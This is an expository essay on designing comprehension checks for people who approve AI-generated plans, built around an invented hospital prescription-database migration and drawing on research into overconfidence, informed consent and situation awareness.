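# Testing Whether Reviewers Understand the Plans They Approve

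## Why an approval does not show understanding

AI systems increasingly do long tasks in two stages, whether the task is a change to a payments program or several months of laboratory research. The system first writes a plan that gives the steps, the reasons for them and the effects it expects. A person then reads the plan and approves it, sends it back or refuses it. The system carries out the steps only after an approval. The person who approves the plan is often the last to look at it before it takes effect.

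In a hypothetical hospital plan, an AI system proposes 40 steps for moving a hospital's prescription records to a new database in one weekend. Some steps copy records, some convert doses to the new format, one switches the wards to the new database, and one near the end erases the old database. The hospital's head of pharmacy has until Friday evening to approve the plan.

The head of pharmacy is the *reviewer*, the person whose approval lets the plan go ahead. An *examiner* is the person or system that tests the reviewer's understanding, and a *comprehension check* is any test of whether a reviewer understands a particular plan. The check measures the reviewer's understanding and not the plan's quality, since a reviewer can understand a bad plan or can approve a good one without knowing what it does.

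Organisations want two things from an approval: a person who answers for the outcome, and protection against bad plans. A signature provides the first whether or not the signer understood the plan. But an approval protects the hospital only if the reviewer would have refused a worse plan. Suppose the AI system's plan had called for erasing the old database before comparing the two sets of records, instead of after. A reviewer who would have signed that version just as readily has not reduced the risk of the weekend's work.

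A reviewer who understands a plan and one who doesn't can both sign it, so the hospital needs another way to tell them apart. The simplest is to ask, as many forms do with a box beside the words "I have read and understood". But two decades of experiments suggest that people are often wrong about whether they understand something, even when they answer honestly.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

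In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding of everyday mechanisms. They found that people tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, and they called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples showing which points meant shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation that had to link each step causally to the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation of it.

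In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), which followed the same design, participants rated their understanding again after the explanation and after the question. After the expert's account, they rated both how much they had really understood beforehand and how much they understood now. For a manual air pump, the question was how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber, and people can inflate tyres for years without knowing the answer.

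Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor report a later calculation from two of the 2002 experiments, in which the fall was d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the first ratings lie above the average of the later ones, compared with 50 per cent if nothing had changed. This is a moderate effect on the average rating. Some participants presumably did know how a zipper works and had no reason to lower their ratings.

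Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion was weak for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for narratives, such as film plots. They did not find it for procedures, such as cooking pasta. People seem to judge fairly well whether they can name a capital or follow a recipe, but to misjudge whether they know what causes what.

A plan looks like a procedure, and the head of pharmacy may judge quite accurately whether they could list the steps of the hospital plan. But knowing why the dose conversion has to finish before the wards switch over, or what a failure halfway through would do to a patient's chart, is causal knowledge, and the 2002 results suggest they would be overconfident about it. This is an inference, since Rozenblit and Keil asked about zippers and can openers, not a 40-step plan.

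### Replications and criticisms

Later researchers have found the illusion in children and in adult experts, and for government policies and mental disorders as well as objects such as zippers. Gaviria and Corredor report that people with a degree overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of training, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works, which matters for anyone choosing reviewers. Their earlier work found a larger illusion for topics that people feel they ought to know about, and reviewers are almost by definition people who ought to know. But their 2024 experiment with 255 students did not find that effect again, so it is still unclear why graduates overrate themselves in their own field.

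The criticisms mostly concern what the fall in ratings measures. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that the wording of the first rating contributed to the fall. People asked how well they "understand" a zipper may report that they know what it does, then lower their rating when the task turns out to be about its parts. So the researchers gave some students the original vague instruction and told others to rate how deeply they understood the physical workings. The exact wording shrank the illusion considerably (d = 0.60 for the difference between the groups), removing it for the air pump and reducing it for the zipper.

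*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes the same point with a Bluetooth speaker. Someone who asks how it works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses short-range radio waves. Some of the apparent self-deception may therefore come from ambiguity in the word "understand". That makes the participants less to blame, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because a reviewer who ticks "I have understood this plan" can truthfully mean only that they know what the plan is for.

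*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments, each with between 240 and 327 online participants. People rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the things they had not explained as well as for the one they had. After trying to explain how a speedometer works, for example, participants claimed to know less about how snow forms. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, in the second experiment by about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something. Some of the classic drop in ratings after an explanation therefore comes from asking the same question twice, and the rest may come as much from a general loss of confidence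 as from discovering a particular gap in understanding.

In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson objected that re-rating everything on one page invites people to compare the items. Wilson had participants explain six devices and rate twelve, and still found that ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained. Part of the fall lasted a week. Wilson also names a rival explanation, regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people give them a second time. But this drift alone should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it does not easily explain a drop in a group's average unless the experimenter happened to pick items that people had rated too high.

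These criticisms mean that a reviewer's loss of confidence after trying to explain the hospital plan does not show that they had misunderstood it, because explaining some other plan might have shaken them just as much. An examiner can instead use what the reviewer says in the explanation, or their answer to a question like the one about the air pump. Doctors use explanations this way in teach-back, where a patient puts the doctor's instructions into their own words.

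### The same gap with AI systems

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an illusion of understanding among people using AI. They gave 40 participants in supervised sessions, and another 107 online, a spreadsheet-like display that explained an AI model's individual decisions using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the inputs that contributed to it. The participants, who had no technical training, tried to work out from these single cases how the model behaves in general. They felt they understood it less once the researchers examined their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), summarising the experiment, says that users felt they understood the model but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. A hospital should worry about this kind of failure, because anyone who approves a plan is relying on a prediction of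 what it will do.

The displays of 2021 were tables of numbers, but current systems give explanations in fluent prose, which seems to raise people's feeling of understanding quite reliably. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants judged charts about AI models with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanation raised their self-rated understanding by an estimated 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43) and their trust by 0.26. Ratings rose about as much among people with at least a master's degree as among people without one. Both figures are based on self-reports, so participants' actual understanding may or may not have improved.

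Experiments that test people's understanding as well as asking them to rate it provide stronger evidence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied annotators, people who label material by hand, on a task that called for personal judgement. In one set of experiments, every form of help from a language model raised the annotators' ratings of their own understanding of the task and the community it concerned, but did not significantly change how often they failed understanding checks. They failed 11.6 per cent of these checks across all conditions. The checks mainly measured attention, however, and could have missed a modest gain or loss in understanding.

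*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found a starker mismatch between felt and actual understanding. Its 85 participants did two learning tasks with either an ordinary AI assistant or one of three modes designed to make people think harder. Those who used the ordinary assistant rated their understanding highly but had the lowest measured learning. A mode called future-self explanations brought felt and actual understanding closest together but required more mental work, while a mode that offered guided hints produced the most learning. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers also judged their understanding inconsistently. Of the 33 developers, 18 gave AI-generated code and their own code the same comprehension rating, though all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated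 code less well.

Evidence is mixed on whether better explanations from the AI system would help reviewers. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews an experiment on stock prices in which explanations helped people judge whether a model's outputs were correct, and later work in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong outputs. Readers may also interpret an explanation in ways its designers did not intend, which *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes as a consistent finding of studies that have examined this.

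Having a knowledgeable system at hand may add to the problem. Wilson cites an experiment in which people rated their own understanding of a made-up phenomenon higher when they were told that scientists understood it and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay rather than an experiment, predicts that such illusions will grow as AI answers become easier to get. The head of pharmacy is in much the same position as those participants, because the system that wrote the hospital plan is a click away.

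### Signing a form and understanding it

Nobody in these AI experiments approved a plan that a system then carried out. Medical consent is a closer parallel, because a person reads about a proposed procedure and signs a form, and somebody else then goes ahead. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a minor diagnostic procedure, including its purpose, risks and alternatives, and then asked them eight multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers recruited the participants through Facebook, WhatsApp and personal e-mail, and none were patients or about to undergo a procedure.

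On average, participants answered 6.81 of the eight questions correctly and rated their own comprehension at 4.22 out of 5. These averages don't show whether the people who felt sure were the ones who knew the answers. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so self-ratings accounted for about an eighth of the variation in how people ranked on the test. The test was fairly easy, and a harder one might have shown a stronger link, since scores bunched near the top left less variation for self-ratings to predict. Self-reported familiarity with medical terms had almost no relation to the score.

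The average also doesn't show which questions people got wrong. About 95 per cent answered the easiest question correctly and 65 per cent the hardest. People did well on the purpose of the procedure and its risks, but worse on what consent implies and what would follow from refusing.

Tănase and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign. 56 per cent said yes, 38 per cent said it would depend on the situation, and 6 per cent said no. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between these groups, so a person's willingness to sign indicated almost nothing about whether they had understood. The study used volunteers and an imaginary procedure, which makes it weak evidence about hospitals and even weaker evidence about AI plans. Still, the finding fits the idea that people decide whether to sign for other reasons, such as trust in the person asking.

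### Three failures that look alike

Asking reviewers "Do you understand?" is therefore a poor test, though it has some value. In the Romanian study, people who felt surer scored somewhat higher, and a "no" is useful to the examiner. A "yes" is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may mean something different by "understand" or may have mistaken the fluency of the AI system's explanation for their own grasp of the plan.

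An approval can also be uninformative for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The head of pharmacy may not have read the hospital plan, or may have read only the opening summary. Or they may have read all 40 steps carefully and still believe that the old database will stay available as a fallback after the weekend, even though a step near the end erases it. The experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth describe this last kind of reviewer, who would approve the plan in good faith.

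A reviewer can also understand the plan and defer to the AI system anyway. Suppose the head of pharmacy knows that the erasure is irreversible and thinks that the comparison of records before it covers too few patients. They still approve the plan, because the system's earlier plans went well and they assume it has accounted for this. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of one's own checking and judgement. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) expresses the attitude in a user's words: "It usually gets things right, so why bother?" The paper focuses on users who skip the explanations for that reason, so automation bias can cause a failure to read as well as deference.

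Comprehension checks can catch reviewers who did not read the plan or misunderstood it, but not those who understand it and defer. A reviewer who skipped the steps cannot answer questions about them, and one who expects the old database to survive the weekend will reveal that mistake when asked how the hospital would recover from a fault on Monday. A reviewer who defers will answer every question correctly, including the one about the thin comparison of records, and then approve the plan.

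## Deciding what the reviewer has to understand

A comprehension check covers only what the examiner thinks to ask about. The hospital plan has 40 steps, and nobody could question the head of pharmacy about all of them before Friday evening. So before writing any questions, the examiner needs a short list of *comprehension targets*, which are what the reviewer must understand about a plan for the approval to count.

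What a reviewer has to understand depends on what the understanding is for. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a materials scientist and a community representative, who can both understand a new technology well enough for their own duties while knowing different things about it. In research ethics, *What Should Research Participants Understand to Understand They Are Participants in Research?* (Wendler and Grady, 2008) starts from the interests of people invited to join a study. Its list includes three facts: the project seeks knowledge that will benefit others, the investigators will rely on participants' efforts to get it, and taking part will change what participants do and what happens to them to some stated extent.

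Approval is meant to stop bad plans, so a fact belongs on the list if misunderstanding it could lead a reviewer to approve a plan they should refuse, or to miss the need to stop one that is going wrong.

### The hospital plan in full

The invented hospital is moving its prescription records because the maker of the old database will soon stop supporting it. In steps 1 to 17, the AI system copies the records and converts the doses to the new format. The new database rejects doses in the old format, so if the wards switched too early, they would find prescriptions missing. At step 18, the system makes the old database read-only, so programs can still look things up in it but nobody can add anything. At step 19, it switches the wards to the new database, where doctors and nurses then record prescriptions and allergies.

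The hospital also has a program that warns doctors when they prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. Until step 31, this program looks up allergies in the old database. If a nurse records a penicillin allergy after step 19, it goes into the new database, and a doctor who then prescribes penicillin gets no warning. If the move runs on schedule, this gap lasts about two hours on Saturday night, when the wards record few allergies. If the move halts between steps 18 and 31, the gap stays open until somebody notices. No step in the plan mentions the gap, so the reviewer has to work it out from steps 18 and 31.

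At step 32 the system enters a test allergy for a made-up patient and checks that a warning appears. At step 34 it compares the two databases for 500 of the hospital's 60,000 patients, and at step 38 it erases the old database, leaving no copy. Until then the hospital can return to the old database, but staff would have to re-enter by hand everything they had recorded since the switch. The database engineer on duty can halt the move at any time, and must halt it if the warning fails to appear or the comparison shows a wrong dose. A monthly report on antibiotic use will stop working because it reads from the old database. The AI system considered running both databases side by side for a month, but rejected this because staff would have had to enter every prescription twice.

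Something similar has happened in real hospitals. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), describes a site-by-site move to a new records system. Sites still on the old system checked new prescriptions against a shared database. A coding error in the new system had been sending that database wrong drug identifiers since as early as October 2020, but staff at a site on the old system noticed only in March 2023. The search for the cause turned up further errors in medication and allergy data. VA OIG counted about 250,000 affected patients, though officials could not tell which of them had been harmed. The software's maker had tested whether data reached the shared database, but not whether it was accurate when sites on the old system used it. An approver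 who had to explain which safety checks relied on the data, and who had tested those checks, might have discovered the missing test, though nobody could have expected them to spot the coding error itself.

### Finding the candidates

For most plans, a reviewer might have to understand eight kinds of things: the purpose, the steps that cause the main effects, the assumptions, the irreversible steps, the side effects, the signs of failure, the conditions for stopping, and the alternatives the AI system rejected.

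The main effects usually come from a few steps. In the hospital plan, these are the switch of the wards, the redirection of the allergy warnings and the erasure. Most of the other steps copy or convert records. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, some of whom draft plans jointly with an AI system. One said that joint drafting builds a shared understanding of how data flows through the program and how its key components are linked. An examiner wants to know something similar about the main effects.

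An assumption is anything that has to be true for the plan to work, such as that the 500 patients in the comparison resemble the other 59,500. The reviewer may also need to understand the rejected alternatives, because they show what the hospital gives up by approving this plan. Irreversible steps deserve attention in any plan, because a reviewer who doesn't know which step is irreversible can't know when their last chance to intervene will pass. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate confirmation before an AI system takes an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its ordinary scope.

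Signs of failure and conditions for stopping matter mainly after the approval, and they are easy to neglect when the plan itself looks good. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the available interventions and their likely consequences among the things people overseeing an AI system need to be aware of. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the AI system had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work. A reviewer who understands every step of a plan can still miss a departure from it if they don't know what one would look like.

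### Ranking by harm and leaving things out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with nonprescription medicines, whose labels carry more messages than anyone can sensibly test. *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises manufacturers to choose as their primary objectives the messages with the greatest clinical consequence for the consumer, such as the dose or when to stop taking the drug. Less critical messages, such as advice to keep to a healthy diet, can be secondary objectives, and manufacturers need not test the rest. They set a target level of comprehension in advance, but only for the primary objectives.

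An examiner can rank the candidates in a plan by writing down what a reviewer who misunderstood each one would do, and what would happen as a result. If the head of pharmacy wrongly believes that the antibiotic report will keep working, someone will complain next month and the hospital will fix it. If they wrongly believe that the old database will survive the weekend, they may let the erasure go ahead on weak evidence, and nobody can undo it. The examiner should also ask whether anyone else would catch the mistake in time. Misunderstanding the dose conversion is less dangerous than it sounds, because ward staff would notice missing prescriptions at once.

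The examiner can leave out facts that would change no decision, mistakes that another safeguard would catch before they did harm, and things the reviewer almost certainly knows. The head of pharmacy hardly needs to be asked why the hospital is moving its records. Difficulty is a bad reason to leave something out. The allergy gap, for example, is the hardest problem in the plan to spot and one of the most dangerous.

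The plan should still include anything the examiner leaves out of the check. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, argue that what researchers must tell a volunteer differs from what the volunteer must understand. They imagine a drug trial in which a volunteer is told about risks A and B and warned that there may be unknown risks. If nobody knows of risk C, the volunteer's consent is valid. If the researcher knows of risk C and doesn't mention it, the consent is invalid, even though the volunteer understands the same things in both cases. Disclosure therefore has a separate purpose, which is to stop the researcher from controlling the decision by withholding facts.

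Their list of what a volunteer must understand has only three items: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. That would be too little for a reviewer, because a volunteer gives up some of their own rights and may choose to do so without knowing much, whereas the head of pharmacy is deciding about risks to patients.

### Whether there is a minimum level of understanding

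A ranking puts the targets in order but does not settle how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum that they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. It is the least understanding of a task that a person must retain, in a given role and while working with AI, for their oversight to remain meaningful. They divide it into three capacities:

- *Verification* is the ability to test the AI system's output and find unsupported steps or contradictions behind fluent language. The head of pharmacy would show it by asking whether 500 patients are enough to justify erasing everyone's old records.
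- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning, including its dependencies and assumptions, under time pressure and without an automated summary. Here it would mean working out why the allergy warnings still depend on the old database.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when the work should not go on and to refer the problem to someone else, for instance when the test warning fails to appear.

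Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. Their threshold concerns what a person retains in a role over months of working with AI, while a comprehension target applies to a single plan. The three capacities are still useful for checking a draft list of targets. If every target is a fact about what some step does, the list probably leaves out verification and boundary awareness.

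They also make the stronger claim that oversight often "collapses at a threshold" rather than declining steadily. On ordinary days, they argue, the AI system makes up for gaps in a person's understanding, so nothing seems wrong. When something unusual happens, the person has to work out which assumption failed and can't. This is plausible, but it only explains why a loss of understanding would be discovered suddenly, which could happen even if the loss was gradual.

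There is little evidence for a collapse. *Position* makes an argument but reports no experiment, and Lin and colleagues leave later studies to determine which capacities weaken under which kinds of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that overseeing automated systems erodes the skills it requires, but this supports a gradual loss of skill rather than a sudden collapse past a threshold.

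The nearest data come from research on reading. In *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, 3,534 high school students took a test of background knowledge about ecology and then a reading test on the same topic. Below a certain level of knowledge, students who knew more understood only slightly more of what they read (a coefficient of 0.18). Above it, the relationship was much stronger (0.81), though comprehension did not change suddenly at that level. The study did not test oversight, but if reviewers are similar, a short briefing may do little to help someone with almost no background in the subject. No study establishes where the hospital should set its minimum, so it has to choose one by weighing the harm a misunderstanding would do.

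### What a team can know and what one person must

The hospital also has to decide whose understanding counts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations for teams at AI companies. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions adequately, in a depth that depends on the aspect. No one person has to be able to answer everything, because AI research is too collaborative, but the team still fails if there is one critical gap that nobody can fill.

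Zhu and colleagues say a group understands something collectively if its members can find and combine one another's expertise, examine disagreements, and keep up this ability as people leave. Under this definition, it isn't enough for each member to know a part.

Combining expertise is difficult. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarises 65 studies of groups whose members held different pieces of information. The groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. When the right answer depended on facts split among the members, they were far less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had all the information. Reviewers could easily miss the allergy gap in a meeting for the same reason. The database engineer knows that the old database becomes read-only, and a pharmacist knows that the warnings use its data, but neither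 fact sounds alarming alone.

A team can share the understanding of a target when one member's knowledge settles the matter and the reviewer can reach that person before deciding, as with the details of the dose conversion. One person must understand the whole target when the danger comes from combining facts, or when there will be no time to ask others. The head of pharmacy, for example, has to understand the whole allergy gap before signing. The engineer on duty has to know the conditions for stopping, because the head of pharmacy may be asleep at three on Sunday morning. The examiner should therefore question the engineer about those conditions as well.

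Coworkers may also rely on the approver's knowledge without checking it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people in meetings make decisions about connecting systems assuming that the approver knows exactly how the code works.

### Targets and a pass rule for the hospital plan

Seven targets cover the decisions the head of pharmacy has to make. Four are critical, because a mistake about any of them could injure patients or leave the hospital unable to reverse the change.

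| Target | What the reviewer has to understand | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy gap | Between steps 18 and 31, newly recorded allergies trigger no warning, and a halt prolongs this | Yes |
| Erasure | After step 38 the hospital cannot return to the old database | Yes |
| Comparison | The evidence for erasing it covers 500 of 60,000 patients | Yes |
| Stopping | Who can halt the move, and which results oblige them to | Yes |
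| Dose conversion | It must finish before the wards switch, or prescriptions will be missing | No |
| Going back | Before step 38 this is possible, but staff must re-enter recent records by hand | No |
| Rejected alternative | Running both databases for a month would have kept a fallback, at the cost of double entry | No |

A reasonable pass rule would require all four critical targets and any two of the other three. An ordinary pass mark of 80 per cent would be weaker, because a reviewer who missed only the allergy gap would still pass with six out of seven, or 86 per cent. Understanding is this uneven in practice. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, which pooled the results of many studies, found that about 76 per cent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55 per cent could name at least one risk.

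The list of critical targets also has to stay short, because each added target makes it harder to pass. If a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each target, and the chances are independent, they will meet all four critical targets about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If all seven were critical, that would fall to 48 per cent. The real figures would probably be higher, since a reviewer who understands one part of a plan is more likely to understand the others.

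The hospital should set the rule before anyone answers a question. *Exploring understanding of “understanding”* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) describes what can happen otherwise. A panel of experts had agreed on what people must understand before they join a biobank, a store of biological samples for research. The researchers turned this list into a quiz with a pass mark of 100 per cent and gave it to a national sample of US adults. About a third failed, even though anyone who got an item wrong could reread the relevant passage and answer another question on it.

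After seeing these results, the panel no longer agreed on some of the items, and more than 30 per cent of respondents were now willing to enrol people who had got them wrong. "We all kinda backed down," one member said. The panel may have been right the second time, since most of the members interviewed wanted a low threshold for biobanks, many of them because the risk to participants is low. But an examiner who sets the standard only after seeing the head of pharmacy's answers on Friday evening will be tempted to lower it for a much worse reason, which is that the engineers are already booked for the weekend.

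The rule should also state what happens when a reviewer fails. In the hospital plan, if the reviewer misses a critical target, the move could wait until they understand that target or the AI system changes the plan. For example, if the system redirected the allergy warnings before switching the wards, the gap would disappear and the head of pharmacy would have one less thing to understand.

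## Writing questions that memory of the text cannot answer

Once the examiner has chosen the seven targets, the easiest questions to write for the head of pharmacy come straight from the plan's text. For example, "At which step does the old database become read-only?" has one right answer, step 18, and anyone can mark it. But the head of pharmacy could find that answer by searching the plan for "read-only", without learning what the step means for patients.

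A better question about the same part of the plan is: "The move stops at step 25. A nurse then records a new penicillin allergy, and a doctor prescribes penicillin for that patient. What does the prescribing screen show?" The screen shows the prescription with no warning, because the move stopped inside the allergy gap, when the warning program still looks in the old database. The reviewer has to work this out from several steps, so the examiner can let them keep the plan open while they answer.

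Wrong answers to this question can also show what a reviewer has misunderstood. A reviewer who expects a warning probably thinks that the program already reads the new database. A reviewer who expects the nurse to get an error message remembers that the old database is read-only, but not that the wards have stopped using it. The examiner can also ask about a patient whose allergy the hospital recorded a year ago. The warning appears for this patient because the old database holds the entry. A reviewer who assumes that a halted move breaks everything will get this wrong.

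### Remembering a text and understanding it

Psychologists who study reading make the same distinction. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, describe three main levels at which people process a text. At the level of wording, readers recognise words and work out the grammar. At the level of stated content, called the *textbase*, they grasp the ideas the text expresses and how these connect. At the deepest level, they combine the text with what they already know to build a *situation model*, a working picture of what the text describes rather than a memory of its wording. Kintsch and Rawson treat the levels as convenient labels and do not claim that the mind stores them separately.

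Their example is a passage explaining that blood flows from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones through valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader who has grasped only the stated content could recite the passage and say that it is about valves, but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works without understanding how the chambers fit together. Similarly, the head of pharmacy could report accurately that step 18 makes the old database read-only and that step 31 redirects the allergy warnings, and still not see what happens to an allergy that a nurse records between those steps.

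Readers do not reliably make that kind of inference. Kintsch and Rawson report that readers typically infer the causes of events but not their consequences. People who read that dark clouds gathered and then that a downpour ended will infer that the clouds brought rain. If they read only about the clouds, they may not think of rain. Readers also form a new link between two ideas only when they have both in mind at once, and people can hold only about four items in short-term memory. Steps 18 and 31 are far enough apart that a reviewer may not have both in mind together. To find good questions, an examiner can therefore start with facts that are far apart in the plan and dangerous only in combination.

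Asking the question may lead the reviewer to make the connection. Someone told that Fred is taller than Mary, and Mary taller than Tim, may not compare Fred with Tim until somebody asks. So a correct answer about the penicillin allergy shows that the head of pharmacy can work out the consequence, but not that they did so while reading. That is good enough for the allergy gap, since they will know about it before they sign. But the answer is much weaker evidence that they understand dangers the examiner did not think to ask about.

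### Noticing, understanding and projecting

A reviewer may also have to follow the plan while the AI system carries it out. To test this, the examiner can borrow from research on *situation awareness*, a concept from aviation that the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995. People notice the relevant things around them, then understand what these mean, and then project what will happen next. On Saturday night, the engineer on duty might notice that the move has halted at step 25, understand that the warnings still depend on the old database, and project that the next new allergy will trigger no warning.

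People can do well at one level and badly at another. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, put 16 students without boating licences in a ship simulator. After some training, each student steered a cargo ship along one stretch of the Danish coast and let an autopilot steer it along another. The researchers froze the simulation at unpredictable moments to ask questions, two for each level. These included how many vessels were close by (noticing), how much water lay under the keel (understanding) and how the ship would change course at the next waypoint (projecting).

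With the autopilot on, the students did clearly worse on projecting (p = 0.0001). Their overall scores for noticing and understanding did not fall significantly, although the students were worse at counting nearby vessels. An examiner who had asked only about the present situation might have concluded that the autopilot did little harm.

With 16 students, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects on the other two levels. The questions also may not have tested the levels they were meant to test. One of the two projection questions asked for the distance to the next waypoint, which a tablet on the bridge displayed, so a student who had recently looked at the tablet could answer it. An examiner could make the same mistake with the hospital plan by writing a question about the future whose answer is already in the text.

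Accident reports are a poor guide to which level needs testing. Most reports of accidents at sea identify failures to notice something. Müller-Plath and colleagues suggest that this is because people can say afterwards what they did not see, but almost nobody can report that they failed to project what would happen next. A hospital that based its questions on its own incident reports might therefore ask too few about consequences.

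Research on AI explanations has found a similar unevenness among readers. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 online participants four types of explanation of simple AI models. For each, participants judged one statement about information the explanation gave and another about information it left out. For example, an explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that £2,000 more income would have been enough. That would not tell them whether income mattered more than their debts, though many people might think it would.

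For all four types of explanation, participants did better on information the explanation gave than on information it left out. They most often read too much into the two types they understood most easily, and those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. The models were much simpler than a 40-step plan, but AI systems write plans to be easy to follow, so reviewers may well read too much into them too. An examiner can test for this with a question whose correct answer is that the plan doesn't include that information.

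### Six types of question

Six types of question make it hard for a reviewer to answer by repeating the plan.

| Type | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed condition | The hospital runs the move on a Monday morning instead of a Saturday night. Which risk grows most? | The allergy gap, because the wards record more allergies then |
| Removed step | The system skips step 18, so the old database still accepts entries. Does the allergy gap close? | No. After step 19 nurses use the new database, so new allergies still don't reach the old one |
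| Conflicting goals | The move is late and can finish by Monday only if the comparison covers fewer patients. What should the hospital do? | Postpone the erasure, because nobody can undo it |
| Fault diagnosis | On Sunday a ward finds that some prescriptions are missing. Where would you look first? | The dose conversion, because the new database rejects doses in the old format |
| Two similar plans | Another version compares 5,000 patients, but redirects the allergy warnings only after the comparison. What is better and worse about it? | It gives stronger evidence for the erasure, but the allergy gap lasts longer |
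| Missing information | How does the system choose the 500 patients for the comparison? | The plan doesn't say, so the reviewer should ask |

The removed-step question is harder than it looks because a reviewer who has heard of the allergy gap may blame it on the old database being read-only, and so expect the gap to close if the database stays writable. To answer correctly, they have to know where nurses enter allergies and where the program looks for them.

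Asking a reviewer to choose between two similar plans comes closest to what an approval is for, since it tests whether the reviewer would refuse a worse plan. The examiner should also ask for reasons, since a reviewer who guesses will be right half the time. Reasons also matter in questions about conflicting goals, because competent people may disagree about what to give up. A reviewer who would rather finish late than postpone the erasure may still understand the plan well.

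In *I'm the new hire on a codebase I didn't write*, Berdy (2026), an engineer, describes trying questions of this kind on himself. He had joined a software company, where he added code to its main program almost every day. An AI system wrote much of that code, and he reviewed and accepted it. He then set up a daily quiz on what the program would do in particular situations, and got three of the first ten questions right. One question concerned a temporary freeze on code changes that exempted changes labeled "hotfix" and "urgent". He thought either label would be enough, but the program required both. Ten questions put to one newcomer are weak evidence, but months of approving code had evidently not taught him to predict what it would do.

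### Trying the questions on people who have not read the plan

Some questions that seem to test understanding are easy to answer without reading the plan. For example, almost anyone would say yes to "Should the hospital check that the allergy warnings work before it erases the old database?", even though the question involves two critical targets.

Test makers have known about this problem for decades. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990) describes giving undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, the US college admission test, without the passages. The students still scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and questions that were hard for ordinary test takers tended to be hard without the passages too. The researchers concluded that the questions substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.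 Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, a report from the organisation that developed the test, accept that people can answer some reading questions without the passage even on carefully constructed tests.

Passages may still help people who can score above chance without them, and people who read widely would probably do better either way. In 2006 Keenan and Betjemann reported that on 56 of the 65 questions in a children's reading test, people who had not seen the passages answered correctly more often than chance would predict. More worryingly, children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the questions that did not depend on the passage, so those questions could not identify the children the test was meant to find.

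PAR, a test publisher, acknowledges the argument that prior knowledge is part of successful reading, but says that questions readers can answer from prior knowledge alone are widely seen as a major threat to a test's validity. Prior knowledge helps a reviewer, but if the head of pharmacy can answer a question from general experience, the answer doesn't show that they know what this particular plan does. The best questions are often those where general experience suggests the wrong answer. For example, a pharmacist who had not read the hospital plan would expect a newly recorded allergy to trigger a warning.

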